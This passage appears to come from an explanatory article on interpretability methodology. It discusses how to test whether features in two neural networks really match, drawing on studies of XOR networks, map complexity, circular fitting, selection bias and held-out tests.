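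The same reasoning applies to two networks, since each could be aligned with the same algorithm whether or not it uses that algorithm. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, but misses any features that a model represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks, though one of their results suggests a partial remedy. As Pythia models trained, the map needed for a perfect score became simpler, so the map's complexity provides information that the score doesn't. A researcher could report scores for several kinds of map, from a rotation to a small neural network, and test each kind on both the trained model and an untrained one.

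### Several explanations that all pass

Other hypotheses may also fit even when the tested one gets a perfect score with a simple map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

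Researchers first searched a network for circuits, meaning parts that compute XOR correctly without the rest of the network, and found 85. On average, each circuit could be read as a sequence of logic gates in 536 ways. They then took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could implement the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly under interchange interventions, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

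As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect placement. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that tiny networks may not be representative of language models, though they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale. For matched features, their findings imply that two networks can both align perfectly with an algorithm without using the same one, because each may align equally well with other algorithms. The result for several gates is somewhat encouraging. If more tasks leave fewer possible explanations, then a pair of features that passes on several different tasks is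 much better supported than one that passes on a single task many times.

They also suggest that the dispute over the subspace illusion is about what an explanation is for. If the aim is to predict and control outputs, a direction that works through a dormant pathway is good enough. The same distinction is helpful for matched features. A team that wants to reuse a steering vector in a new model needs only a reliable effect, but a claim that both models use the same feature requires evidence about their normal runs.

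Testing what a hypothesis leaves out can eliminate some false explanations. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared over thirty measures of validity on ten simulated systems with known explanations and deliberately broken versions of those explanations. Only measures that intervened on the system, including on variables the explanation treats as irrelevant, reliably separated the valid explanations from the broken ones. In a test of matched features, this would mean also changing B's activations outside the matched direction. If that changes the behaviour just as much, the match leaves out something important.

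### Fitting and testing on the same effects

A test is circular if the researcher chose the match, or trained the map, to produce the effect that the test measures. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall. For each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, Makelov and colleagues trained a new direction to make the model answer a question about one fact with the answer to the other. They then measured the direction's effect on the same pair. Success shows little, because the direction only has to produce that one answer and may not work for any other landmark.

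Selection can have the same effect without any training. Suppose a researcher compares a latent's effect profile in A with those of many latents in B and keeps the most similar one. If the cosines between unrelated latents vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 100 will be about 0.25, and the highest of 10,000 about 0.39. Reporting that cosine as a test result would make a chance similarity look like a moderate match.

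The usual safeguard against a lucky match is to test it on new prompts. If the best partner scored highest by luck on the original prompts, its score should fall back towards zero on others. *Model Alignment Search* includes this step. But new prompts from the same task can't show whether the map has learned the task itself. For example, a stitch that pairs colours with digits will work just as well on new pictures of the same ten colours.

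Holding out whole concepts is a stricter test. A linear map can fit as many independent directions as the space has dimensions, even if the directions don't correspond, but it would then get a held-out direction right only by chance. Murphy and Brostow ran this kind of test on held-out words. For sentiment, the researcher could fit the map on other attitudes and emotions and leave out praise, complaint and closely related concepts. Otherwise the map could pass because it was fitted on a near-synonym.

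Two features that do the same thing should have the same effects even on outcomes that weren't used to match them, so it also helps to test on held-out outcomes. If the researcher trained the map to raise the log-odds of "great" over "terrible", a test on "excellent" and "awful" is only slightly different. A more informative test would check whether steered reviews give higher star ratings, or whether the model now recommends the restaurant to a friend.

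The cleanest design fits the map between models without using any data on steering or ablation effects, as Sadeghi and Becker do, so any success at steering is a real prediction. The researcher still has to choose the layer and steering strength using prompts that are not in the test.

### The same effect from different causes

Steering sets a feature's value directly, so it doesn't test what normally activates the feature. Two features can have exactly the same effects but respond to different things. Suppose model A has a feature that is active when the text is in French, and model B has one that is active when the user wants an answer in French. Steering with either makes the model answer in French. In ordinary French conversations the two features are active together, so they would also pass a test of correlated activations.

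The language of the prompt and the language of the reply differ when someone pastes in a French letter and asks for a summary in English, or writes in English and asks for a French translation. Smith and colleagues' colour and digit networks differ in the same way. Both identify ten classes, and on images where colour and digit always agree, the labels don't show which one a network relies on. Claiming that two features are equivalent therefore requires texts that separate the possible causes as much as it requires interventions.

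Correlational measures such as CKA are a poor substitute because they often fail tests of function, according to work cited in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024). To compare what causes the features to activate, the researcher needs to change only one part of the input, such as the requested language, and check that both features respond.

Features with the same causes and effects may still belong to different circuits. For example, one network can compute XOR by checking whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then outputting true if the first condition holds but the second doesn't. Another can check whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then output true if either condition holds. The final feature is active on the same inputs in both networks, and steering it has the same effect.

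Ablating the intermediate steps distinguishes the two networks. If we remove "both are true" from the first network, it makes a mistake only when both inputs are true. Removing either step from the second network causes a mistake only when one particular input is true and the other is false. The same approach could work in language models, but researchers would first have to find the intermediate steps. GPT-2 and Pythia would be good models to try this on because they seem to use different circuits to choose between Mary and John, yet a feature for the right name might well pass every test of its causes and effects in both.
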